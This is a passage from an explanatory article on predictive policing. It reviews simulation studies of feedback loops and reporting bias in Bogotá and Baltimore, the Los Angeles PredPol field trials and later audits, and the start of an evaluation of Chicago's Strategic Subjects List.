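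A police department would need three things before it could rely on the filter, and the first is an accurate record of patrol probabilities. Officers answer emergency calls, follow hunches and ignore forecasts, so their movements may differ from the plan. Suppose A and B have equal crime, and A gets 60 percent of the visits but the department believes it gets 90. The filter then keeps six incidents from B for every one from A, which replaces the bias toward A with a bias toward B.

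The department must also visit every district, because no filter can recover incidents from a place where officers never go. If a map shows only the 20 highest-ranked boxes, as in PredPol's field trials, no other box can get a directed patrol. The department would have to send some patrols to places where it expects little crime, and how much it would lose by doing so is a research question. *Decision Making with Limited Feedback* (2018), a follow-up by Ensign and co-workers, treats policing as a problem of partial monitoring, in which a learner gets feedback on only some of its choices. It gives algorithms with a proven bound on regret, the amount lost compared with the best policy in hindsight.

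Finally, what officers record on a visit must track true crime. The filter corrects for how often they go to a district, but not for what they notice there. If two districts have equal crime but officers notice twice as much of it in A, because more of it happens on the street, the filtered urn settles at 67 percent for A. FRA found that, without a filter or any reports from residents, all patrols could end up in the district with less crime if the crime there was easier to see.

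## Baltimore and Bogotá: simulations with other crime data

PredPol defends itself against the Oakland findings by pointing to its use of reported incidents, which it said on its blog come "directly from the victim of the crime itself" (PredPol, 2019). Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that Azavea, which created the rival system HunchLab, made the same argument.

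The defense is partly right. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6 percent. If a system uses only residents' reports, and patrols do not affect what residents report, its forecasts cannot change its data. Uneven reporting can still skew a forecast, as the urn model showed and HRDAG argues.

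### Bogotá: a forecast that uses only victims' reports

Bogotá has unusually detailed figures on crime reporting. Its chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents in 19 districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13 to 33 percent of those victims had reported the crime. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018) also built a crime-forecasting model for the city, based on the same research as PredPol's, and gave partial results from its use in the field in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*.

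Usaquén had the highest victimization rate, 18 percent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 percent. Kennedy's rates were 13 and 28 percent. Per 1,000 residents, that is 180 victims in Usaquén and 130 in Kennedy, but the police would have heard from only about 23 of them in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy.

Akpinar and colleagues used these rates to create six years of artificial crime:

1. They generated crimes across the city with an earthquake-style process.
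2. In each district they deleted crimes at random until the number matched its population and victimization rate. What remained was the true crime.
3. They deleted crimes again, keeping each one with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. What remained was the reported crime.

They then fitted a forecasting model like PredPol's to about four years of data. On each of the next 189 days, they marked as hot spots the 50 one-kilometer squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated the simulation 50 times. Because the model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes, they could attribute errors to the missing reports rather than to a poor choice of model.

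When the model used data on all crimes, it assigned every district about the right number of hot spots. When it used only reported crimes, it assigned Usaquén 20.4 percent of its true number on average and Kennedy 126.1 percent. The minimum amount of actual crime needed for a square to be listed as a hot spot was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims report crimes, as in Kennedy.

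Usaquén's reporting rate was a little over half the district average of 22.7 percent, yet the district lost four fifths of its hot spots. The loss was larger because the number of hot spots is fixed. Many squares probably have just enough crime to make the list, and a moderate undercount removes all of them at once. A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the earthquake formula was not the cause.

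One correction is to divide each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true number, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Suppose one square in Usaquén has 30 crimes and another has 20. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, the police can expect about four reports from the first square and between two and three from the second, but by chance the second will have more reports over a fifth of the time. When that happens, dividing both figures by 0.13 leaves them in the wrong order. A department would also need to know where crimes took place, but the survey gives reporting rates by where victims live.

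The errors did not depend simply on whether a district was rich or poor. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate of 17 percent.

In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, patrols neither discovered nor deterred crime, and reporting rates stayed fixed. The misallocation was therefore present from the first forecast, and feedback could not amplify it. This supports the vendors' claim that using reported incidents can avoid the loop, but it also shows that patrols can be misallocated without a feedback loop. The loop could return if policing changes residents' willingness to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

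As in Oakland, a test on later records would have missed the problem. A survey of victims can show it, but few cities have one with figures for each district. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check that uses only crime records. It compares each area's reporting profile with the profiles of areas with similar crime patterns. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

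### Baltimore: three methods over 300 days

Samin Semsar and colleagues simulated patrols, which the Bogotá simulation left out. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, they compared PredPol's published formula with hot spots policing, in which a department uses simple statistics to find places where recent recorded crimes are concentrated and sends patrols there. Baltimore's police began adopting predictive policing around 2018, without an evaluation of how it might behave there in the long run.

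The simulation used the city's public file of Part 1 crimes, a category of serious offenses that includes assault, robbery, burglary and theft but not drug possession. After cleaning, the file held 207,447 records, which Semsar and colleagues date to 2019 through 2022, although the simulation also needed a year of earlier records. It started on January 1, 2019, and ran for 300 days. Each day, a forecasting method assigned officers to neighborhoods, and the simulation decided which of that day's real crimes they detected. The probability of detecting a crime was

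P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where k is the number of officers in the neighborhood and p, the chance that any one of them detects the crime, is 0.5. One officer therefore detects half of a neighborhood's crimes, two detect 75 percent and four detect about 94 percent. The detected crimes, along with any that residents reported, then joined the records for the next day's forecast.

Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined three choices:

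- 40 or 400 officers
- no reports from residents, or a 40 percent chance that they report each crime
- all crimes, or aggravated assaults only

The simulations included two versions of hot spots policing. Both used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on the map at each past crime and adds the bumps together. The short-memory version used one month of records and the long-memory version at least a year. PredPol used the same records as the long-memory version but gave more weight to recent crimes.

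Accuracy here means the percentage of all crimes that officers detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy over the 300 days in seven of the eight settings and the second highest in the other. It led in only four settings on the first day, and by the last day long-memory hot spots policing led in six.

PredPol was also often the fairest on average. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. It spread officers most evenly across individual neighborhoods in six. But its allocations became less fair over time in more settings than those of the other methods, as these counts show:

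| Settings, out of eight, in which unfairness grew | PredPol | Long-memory hot spots | Short-memory hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality among individual neighborhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap in average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's unfairness also usually grew fastest. The exception was the racial gap in average share of police, which changed fastest under short-memory hot spots policing in five settings. A department that compared the methods at launch might therefore choose PredPol for its fairness and later lose that advantage.

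The direction of the racial bias depended on the crime data. PredPol shifted officers toward Black neighborhoods when the simulations used only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most settings when they used all crimes. In the all-crimes simulations, Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn, which are mostly White, were among the places that most often received more police than their share of crime. Thefts may explain the shift toward White neighborhoods, because they are far more common than assaults and cluster in busy commercial areas. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

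This shift also explains why some racial gaps shrank. In every such case, the trend favored a different racial group from the one whose neighborhoods received more police at the start. If the trend continued, the gap could close and then open in the other direction, so 300 days may be too short to call the smaller gap an improvement.

Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, also found that the direction of the disparity could change in Baltimore, but their evidence is weak. In their simulation, officers detected crimes in Black neighborhoods at less than a tenth of the rate in White ones in 2018, and at thousands of times that rate in 2019. The second ratio is so large because the White rate was close to zero. The paper's separate analysis of 2019, which uses the standard settings, gives a ratio of about 0.09. They also refitted their model each month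 to all recorded crimes, whether or not patrols had detected them, so the simulation had no feedback loop.

### What the Baltimore comparison can support

A feedback loop may have caused the change of leader between the first and last day, but the design allows at least two other possible causes.

For the first day's forecast, Semsar and colleagues assumed that the police knew about every earlier crime in the file. After that, the police learned only of crimes that officers detected or residents reported. Accuracy could therefore fall simply because the new records were sparser, even if the gaps were unrelated to where patrols went. The change also affected the methods unequally. After a month, short-memory hot spots policing no longer used any of the complete records, while the long-memory version still counted them as heavily as new ones. If residents reported 40 percent of crimes and officers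 added few more, about three quarters of the long-memory version's records on the last day would still have come from the complete year before the simulation began. PredPol also used those records but gave them less weight. The long-memory version may have led at the end because it relied more on the older, complete data, an advantage that would disappear as the data aged.

The dates also matter, since the first day was New Year's Day and the last was October 27. The file contains about 140 crimes a day, far fewer of them aggravated assaults, and all 20 runs used the same real crimes. Averaging the runs therefore evens out luck in detection but not anything unusual about those two dates.

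A control run could separate these causes. Each day, it would delete as many records as the simulation did, but at random instead of based on patrols. If the original simulation lost more accuracy than the control, that would be evidence of a loop. The evidence for PredPol's average lead is stronger because it covers 300 days, only the first of which used a complete record. PredPol led in seven of eight settings, but that count doesn't measure the size of its lead.

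The detection formula probably makes the loop much too strong for these crimes. Under the formula, police in a neighborhood with one officer and a 40 percent reporting rate learn of 70 percent of crimes, including 30 percent that they would have missed without the officer. More than two fifths of the neighborhood's records therefore depend on the patrol, but only 6 percent of crime reports come from police on the scene. Akpinar and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests.

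Semsar and colleagues acknowledge two other simplifications. First, they treated recorded crime as true crime. When they write that PredPol over-policed Canton, they mean that it sent more officers there than Canton's share of recorded crime justified. If residents or police had left more crimes unrecorded in Black neighborhoods, the simulation could not show it. Second, they used a single reporting rate of 40 percent, an average of national rates weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes. This excludes the differences in reporting between districts that caused the errors in Bogotá.

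Second, patrols in the simulation deterred nobody, whereas real deterrence would counteract the loop. The evidence that patrols reduce crime is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction, while the Pittsburgh experiment reported 34 percent less serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) includes deterrence in its model of Bolivia. Patrols in the model can reduce crime in one place and push some of it elsewhere, and reporting depends on residents' trust in institutions. The model counts victims and police reports separately, so a rise in reports need not mean a rise in crime.

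### Random crime, with and without the loop

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the feedback loop in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Police recorded about 30 percent of crimes by default, and a larger percentage in squares where PredPol's forecast was higher. By day 48 the squares had separated into heavily and lightly policed groups, and in some runs this was visible by day 10. A few squares that had more crime by chance had attracted patrols, and the additional crimes those patrols recorded kept the forecasts high.

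When Chapman and colleagues removed the recording by police, the hot spots did not form, and PredPol usually correctly treated the random crimes as background. Hot spots also did not form when the default recording rate was higher and patrols added less.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. Semsar and colleagues object that Chapman and colleagues' test without the loop changed the data and not the model, so the disappearance of the hot spots counts against blaming the model. This is a fair point, and Chapman and colleagues also write that the reinforcement comes from police dispatch informed by PredPol. The hot spots required both the forecast and the extra recording. The experiment does show that they can form without a biased history, which agrees with the urn proof.

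Chapman and colleagues describe no cutoff limiting police to the highest-ranked regions, which makes another objection less convincing. Semsar and colleagues write that police went only to the top ten regions, so hot spots would have appeared whatever the model did. In Chapman and colleagues' method, recording instead rises gradually with the forecast, from no increase in squares far below the average to the full increase in squares far above it. To find out how much PredPol's formula contributes, Chapman and colleagues would have needed to run a different forecasting method under the same recording rule. The Baltimore study compared methods in this way, and their unfairness grew at different speeds, which suggests that the formula affects the strength of the loop.

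The speed of the feedback loop in Chapman and colleagues' simulation does not apply to a real city. One of their runs had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per square. When they used more realistic numbers, based on English police data, the loop was weaker, but the forecasts also had little relation to true crime.

### Testing a system in simulation before deployment

Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities run such simulations before they adopt a system. But the results depend on numbers a city may not know, such as how much crime its officers discover. To deal with this, the simulation tool in *FairSense* runs many combinations of assumptions and ranks the assumptions by their effect on the outcome.

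Its developers took the artificial crimes and the forecasting model from the Bogotá study and added a feedback loop. Patrols went to 50 hot spots, where the police discovered between 80 and 100 percent of incidents. Elsewhere they discovered between 20 and 50 percent. The simulation also varied how far the effect of a hot spot extended into neighboring squares, for 105 combinations in all. It measured unfairness by how much districts differed in their number of predicted hot spots relative to true ones. This difference started at 0.739 percent on average, so a check at launch would have found almost no problem, but it reached 21.522 percent by the end.

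The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in how much unfairness grew, and the rate inside them explained about 5 percent. Unfairness grew less when the police learned about more crime in places without extra patrols. The outside rate explained more partly because the developers let it vary by a factor of 2.5, and the inside rate by only 1.25. Even so, the result gives a city a reason to measure, before it buys a system, how much crime it learns about in places without extra patrols.

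In the policing test, the developers varied only the conditions in the city and kept the forecasting model and the number of hot spots fixed, so the test did not compare systems. They also did not check the simulation against real outcomes, because that would require deploying a system under every combination of assumptions, which they call extremely challenging and ethically questionable. They point out that their findings agree with those of Ensign and colleagues, but both sets of findings come from models that assume patrols find crime that would otherwise go unrecorded.

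They suggest that operators compare a simulation with observations after deployment and correct the simulation where the two differ. For policing, some of those observations would have to come from outside the patrol records, such as a victim survey like Bogotá's, repeated after the patrols began.

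## Los Angeles: field trials of PredPol

In Los Angeles, officers used PredPol's maps on patrol, and researchers counted the crimes and arrests that followed. The simulations of Oakland and Baltimore relied instead on assumptions about what officers would find at the places PredPol selected. Mohler and colleagues ran a randomized trial between November 2011 and January 2013 in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions: Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest.

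### Two maps a day

Every day, the PredPol algorithm and a crime analyst separately mapped twenty boxes each, 500 feet on a side, for officers to patrol. A random draw decided which map the division would use for the next 24 hours. North Hollywood and Southwest had new maps for every 12-hour shift. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two. Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls, and chose their own tactics. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Officers used the algorithm's maps on 249 days and the analysts' on 261.

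Five of the researchers on the team had co-founded or advised PredPol, and the other two members worked for the police, one in Los Angeles and one in Kent. The team disclosed the PredPol roles in the paper, but nobody on it was independent of both the company and the police.

The algorithm predicted where crime would occur better than the analysts did. In Southwest, the team scored each method on the days when officers carried the other method's map, so that patrols would not distort the result. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the division's target crimes, compared with 2.1 percent for the analyst's boxes and 1.0 percent for boxes placed at random. In Kent, where officers never saw the forecasts, the algorithm predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as much crime as the analyst in the two divisions tested.

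### The 7.4 percent reduction

The trial's best-known result is that patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4 percent, and patrols based on the analysts' maps by 3.5 percent. These figures do not come from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. For each kind of day, Mohler and colleagues fitted the equation

Y = μ + βX + ε,

where Y is the number of target crimes in a division that day, X is the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, μ is the division's expected crime with no time in the boxes, β is the change in crime per extra minute, and ε is random variation. On algorithm days, β was about −0.00098, or one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. At the average patrol time, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. On analyst days, β was about −0.00047, and the team could not distinguish it from zero.

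The algorithm's effect was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, but Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm's effect was larger. The two values of β differ by about 0.0005, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.0007.

Either figure may also misstate the effect of patrols. The random draw decided which map officers carried, but how long they spent in the boxes depended on how busy they were. On days with a lot of crime, officers probably had more calls to answer and less time for the boxes. Crime would then be lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented none. The pattern of visit lengths suggested to Mohler and colleagues that new calls ended the visits, which is consistent with this concern.

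The published counts allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of day, which avoids this problem. Foothill had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 target crimes a day with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's. Southwest had 981 on algorithm days and 986 on the same number of analyst days. Overall, crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days, but chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 percent in either direction. The trial was therefore too small to detect the advantage of about four percentage points that the regression suggests.

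### Arrests inside and outside the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the trial to see whether the algorithm had led to biased arrests. Two of the three authors had co-founded PredPol. They found no detectable difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66 percent of arrests on analyst days and 67 percent on algorithm days. The total number of arrests in each division did not change significantly either.

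Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in analyst boxes | Arrests in algorithm boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted to equal numbers of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Relative to recorded crime, arrests were significantly lower in Foothill and did not differ significantly in the other two divisions.

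The ethnic comparison inside the boxes is less reassuring than the one for whole divisions because it rests on few arrests. Across the three divisions, 82 of the 169 people arrested in analyst boxes were Black (49 percent), compared with 182 of 326 in algorithm boxes (56 percent). The difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but the test could also have missed a real difference. The test also compares only shares, and even with identical shares, a doubling of arrests would have doubled the number of arrests of Black people at those locations.

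The ratios of arrests to crimes have a different weakness. Brantingham and colleagues count 1,937 recorded crimes in Southwest's algorithm boxes, which covered about 1.3 percent of the division at any time. They also give a citywide figure of about 180,000 crime reports a year, which works out to about 2,750 reports for an average division in 117 days. It is hard to see how 1,937 crimes could have happened inside the boxes while they were active. The count may cover a longer period or include some crimes more than once, but Brantingham and colleagues do not explain it, so the ratios deserve little weight.

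### Why the trial could not detect a feedback loop

The extra arrests could not influence later forecasts, because PredPol used only reports of the three target crime types. Any feedback loop would have been weak, because most of these reports come from victims. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, a philosophy paper that questions the feedback-loop objection, points out that car owners usually discover a theft after the thief has gone, so the suspect's race cannot affect their decision to report it.

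The trial would probably have missed a strong loop as well. Every morning, the algorithm refitted its model to the previous 365 days of reports, from both algorithm and analyst days. The analysts worked from recent reports in the same division. Suppose patrols in the algorithm's boxes had produced ten extra burglary records in one neighborhood in December. In January, both the algorithm and the analyst would have been working from data that included those records, and both might have placed more boxes there. Patrols there would then have increased on both kinds of day, so comparing the two would have shown little or no difference.

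Alternating days is a good way to detect an effect that appears and fades within a day. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol's deterrent effect lasts about two hours, and suggest that future trials could alternate weeks or leave buffer days in between. Neither change would help detect a feedback loop, which works through the records and can build up over months. That would require using the algorithm in some divisions but not others for a long period, then comparing how the records changed.

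A model trained on arrests would have received about twice as many records from the algorithm's boxes as from the analysts'. Those records would also have accumulated in the same places. In Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the analyst's boxes. Brantingham and colleagues advise pessimism about systems that use arrests or discretionary crimes as inputs.

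These results do not show how many of the additional arrests the patrols caused. The algorithm chose busier places, where officers might have made more arrests anyway. It would be useful to compare arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had its map and on days when they did not. Mohler and colleagues made this comparison for crime in Southwest, but Brantingham and colleagues did not report it for arrests.

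### Routine use until 2020

Los Angeles kept using PredPol after the trial. Isaac used arrest data from 2010 to 2017 to compare monthly arrest rates by race in the same three divisions before and after the deployment. This kind of comparison can detect slow changes that comparing alternating days would miss. But over seven years, crime, police leadership and drug enforcement can change for reasons unrelated to the software, and without similar divisions that never used PredPol, an analyst cannot easily separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the software.

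Officers also may not have followed the forecasts very much. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (March 2019) examined PredPol and LASER, a separate program that targeted both places and people. It found that officers usually spent relatively little time in the designated locations and rarely initiated any activity there. Much of the recorded time came from vehicles that were not in service or from officers driving through. Some LASER zones included a police facility, so the tracking system counted cars parked there as police presence.

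Targeted crime had fallen overall as police presence increased, but the results varied by quarter and area. The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from these statistics because other influences on crime were hard to rule out. The tracking data also contained discrepancies between automatic and manual entries. These discrepancies matter because the filter that Ensign and colleagues propose for correcting feedback loops depends on accurate records of where officers went.

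The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. According to a memo reported by BuzzFeed News, Police Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the financial effect of COVID-19, not activists' concerns. He cited projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars (The Next Web, *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*, 2020). After about nine years of trials and use, the city had no clear measurement of whether the software had reduced crime or changed the records.

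### What millions of predictions revealed

Independent researchers could not examine PredPol's actual predictions until journalists found them on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. In 2021, The Markup analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties, including predictions for Los Angeles from February 2018 to April 2020. The neighborhoods with the most predictions generally had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in neighborhoods with fewer predictions than the median or none at all. That was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven.

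PredPol's founders had seen a similar pattern in their own work. A 2018 study led by one of them, cited by The Markup, estimated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as White residents under the algorithm. The team found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because doing so would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

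These disparities could come from feedback loops, older biases in the records, real differences in reported crime or some mixture, so they are not evidence of a loop. A loop would also require officers to act on the predictions, and almost no department released data on whether they did.

The Markup had arrest records from 11 departments, and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction there that day. The Los Angeles trial lacked a comparison like this, which holds the place constant. The finding suggests that arrests may have doubled in the trial more because of the places the algorithm chose than because of the patrols it directed. But it could also mean that the 11 departments mostly ignored the software. When The Markup later asked 37 departments whether they could identify an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction, none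 could.

### How to read a hit rate

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only city that provided enough patrol data to test the software's accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions made between February and December 2018. Plainfield's officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols, and officers happened to visit only 129 of the boxes at the predicted times. The Markup excluded those and checked whether a crime of the predicted type had occurred in each remaining box during the shift. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

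No forecast could have scored much higher than these figures, because PredPol issued 80 predictions a day and Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in 297 days. If the system had placed exactly one box on every crime, its success rate would have been about 1.4 percent. The Los Angeles trial has a similarly low rate when scored in the same way. In Southwest, the algorithm had 40 unpatrolled boxes a day for 117 days, and 46 crimes occurred in them, so about 1 percent of the boxes were successful.

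A better measure for a forecast of rare events is the share of crimes that fall inside its boxes, compared with the share that would fall inside the same number of random boxes. PredPol predicted 34 of Plainfield's 336 crimes, or 10 percent. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and noted that officers who know a city would patrol its trouble spots anyway. In Southwest, the algorithm predicted only 4.7 percent of crimes, but that was nearly five times the share that random boxes would have predicted.

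Patrols complicate both measures. They can deter crimes that the algorithm correctly forecast, which makes the forecast look wrong. Officers can also discover crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded, so even a poor forecast may seem accurate. In Southwest, the share of crimes the algorithm correctly predicted fell from 4.7 percent without directed patrols to 3.9 percent with them. Mohler and colleagues interpret the drop as deterrence, but the difference is only eight crimes (46 without directed patrols and 38 with them, out of nearly equal totals) and could easily be due to chance.

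The Markup avoided the problem by excluding the patrolled boxes, and got similar results when it included them. Excluding them works when officers ignore the forecasts, as in Plainfield. In a department that followed the forecasts, the unpatrolled boxes would be the ones officers had skipped, perhaps because they expected no crime there, and a score based on those boxes would be too low. Plainfield had too few patrolled boxes to show whether patrols deterred crime. No matching crime occurred in the 44 boxes forecast for robbery or assault or the 37 forecast for burglary, but at the success rates elsewhere in the city, the expected number was well below one.

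### Trials in other cities

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested HunchLab by randomly assigning 20 Philadelphia police districts to four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call. The second and third groups also dedicated a patrol car to those areas, marked in the second group and unmarked in the third. The fourth group continued as usual without access to the software. The trial ran for three months on property crime and another three on violent crime.

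Marked cars reduced expected property crime by 31 percent, while the other approaches produced no meaningful reduction. However, the trial had little statistical power because the number of crimes was very small. In the control districts, about 40 percent of the eight-hour shifts in the property phase had no property crime anywhere in the district.

Ratcliffe and colleagues reported HunchLab's accuracy only for the control districts, where patrols could not have affected the result. Their design also let districts develop separate histories, which the Los Angeles design did not. Three months was probably too short for a feedback loop to become visible, but a longer trial of this kind could reveal one. HunchLab also slightly randomized its choice of boxes, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring. If a department recorded the probability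 of each choice, this variation could help an analyst separate the effect of patrols from the effect of location.

The Pittsburgh experiment that Akpinar and colleagues cite came closest to addressing feedback directly. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, targeted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault partly because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby. They divided each of six police zones in half and alternated patrols between the halves every week for a year. Patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes (25.3 percent) than unpatrolled ones. Foot patrols accounted for the reduction, and car patrols had no significant effect.

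Officers made four arrests during the directed patrols in Pittsburgh or in the half hour afterward. Two were for minor drug offenses, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. A model trained on those arrests would have received almost no new data. The department had told officers to talk with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, so the strength of a loop may depend as much on what officers do in a hot spot as on how often they go there. The Los Angeles figures are not directly comparable, because they include every arrest in a box and not only those made during directed patrols. Pittsburgh's alternating design also shared the main limitation of the Los Angeles trial, because both halves of a zone contributed data to the forecasting models, which the researchers updated every week.

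Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found that a 12-month average of past crimes identified long-lasting hot spots most accurately. They used a neural network, which is more complex, only for temporary ones. The temporary hot spots covered 9.0 percent of the city over the year, compared with 1.8 percent for the long-lasting ones, so this part of the program gathered information from a wider area.

In the Shreveport trial, which found no clear reduction in crime, the research organization RAND tested a model that the police department had built itself, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The institute also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six randomized field trials designed to account for crime moving elsewhere.

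### Predictive policing in 2026

The R Street Institute wrote in a 2026 assessment that standalone forecasting products have largely disappeared, but that larger police software packages still include prediction. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, bought HunchLab in 2018 and took over PredPol's customers when PredPol closed. SoundThinking told The Markup in 2023 that it had not bought PredPol's crime-prediction code. The formula that researchers studied in Oakland, Baltimore and Los Angeles may therefore no longer be in commercial use.

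Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited systems that forecast criminal behavior by profiling individuals, but not those that forecast where crime will occur. The R Street Institute recommends that police adopt the remaining tools only with independent validation and bias audits. Newer products may be harder for outsiders to audit than PredPol, whose inventors had published its formula. These products combine predictions about places and people with cameras, facial recognition and other data.

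## Chicago: a list of people at risk of gun violence

Chicago's police used forecasts to choose people instead of places. Their Strategic Subjects List was originally meant to identify likely murder victims. Earlier research had found that homicide victims tended to have been arrested alongside other victims, and the Illinois Institute of Technology used federal money to build a model based on that finding.

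### The list of March 2013

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version for RAND. The model had two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of links to victims one step further away. For example, if police arrested Ann with Ben, and separately arrested Ben with Carl, and Carl was later killed, Ann had a second-degree link to a victim. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It estimated that people with many links had a risk thousands of times that of the general public. This was probably an artifact of the fitted curve, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

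The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone with a score of 500 or more. Its operations center then changed the selection, partly using police intelligence. The 426 people on the list of March 26, 2013, were therefore not simply the 426 with the highest scores.

District commanders received the names with little guidance. In interviews, commanders said they sent officers to listed people's homes, told officers to approach listed people they noticed, or both. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts, and 69 percent did not mention the list. One suggestion from senior officers was to stop arresting listed people for minor offenses, which led to immediate release, and to look for ways to detain them longer. Only one district offered a formal intervention, in which the commander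 and a representative of a nonprofit that coordinated services delivered a letter in person.

### Outcomes over the next year

The department did not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They used each person's age, arrest history, police contacts, links and risk score to estimate p, the probability that someone with those characteristics would be on the list. They then weighted each person by p / (1 − p), so someone with a probability of 50 percent counted as one person and someone with a probability of 1 percent counted as about a hundredth of a person.

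The weighted group carried about as much statistical information as 273 people. It resembled the listed group in most respects, but its average risk score was still lower, at 209 compared with 269. Saunders and colleagues adjusted for this difference, and for a remaining one in second-degree links, in the regressions that produced these estimates:

| Outcome within a year | Estimated factor for listed people | 95 percent interval (author's calculation) |
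|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for any offense | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Contact card, an officer's record of an encounter | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people became victims of shootings or homicides, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on it. After the list appeared, citywide homicides fell by about four a month, but Saunders and colleagues found similar drops when they gave the statistical model false start dates in the preceding months, and concluded that the decline was already under way.

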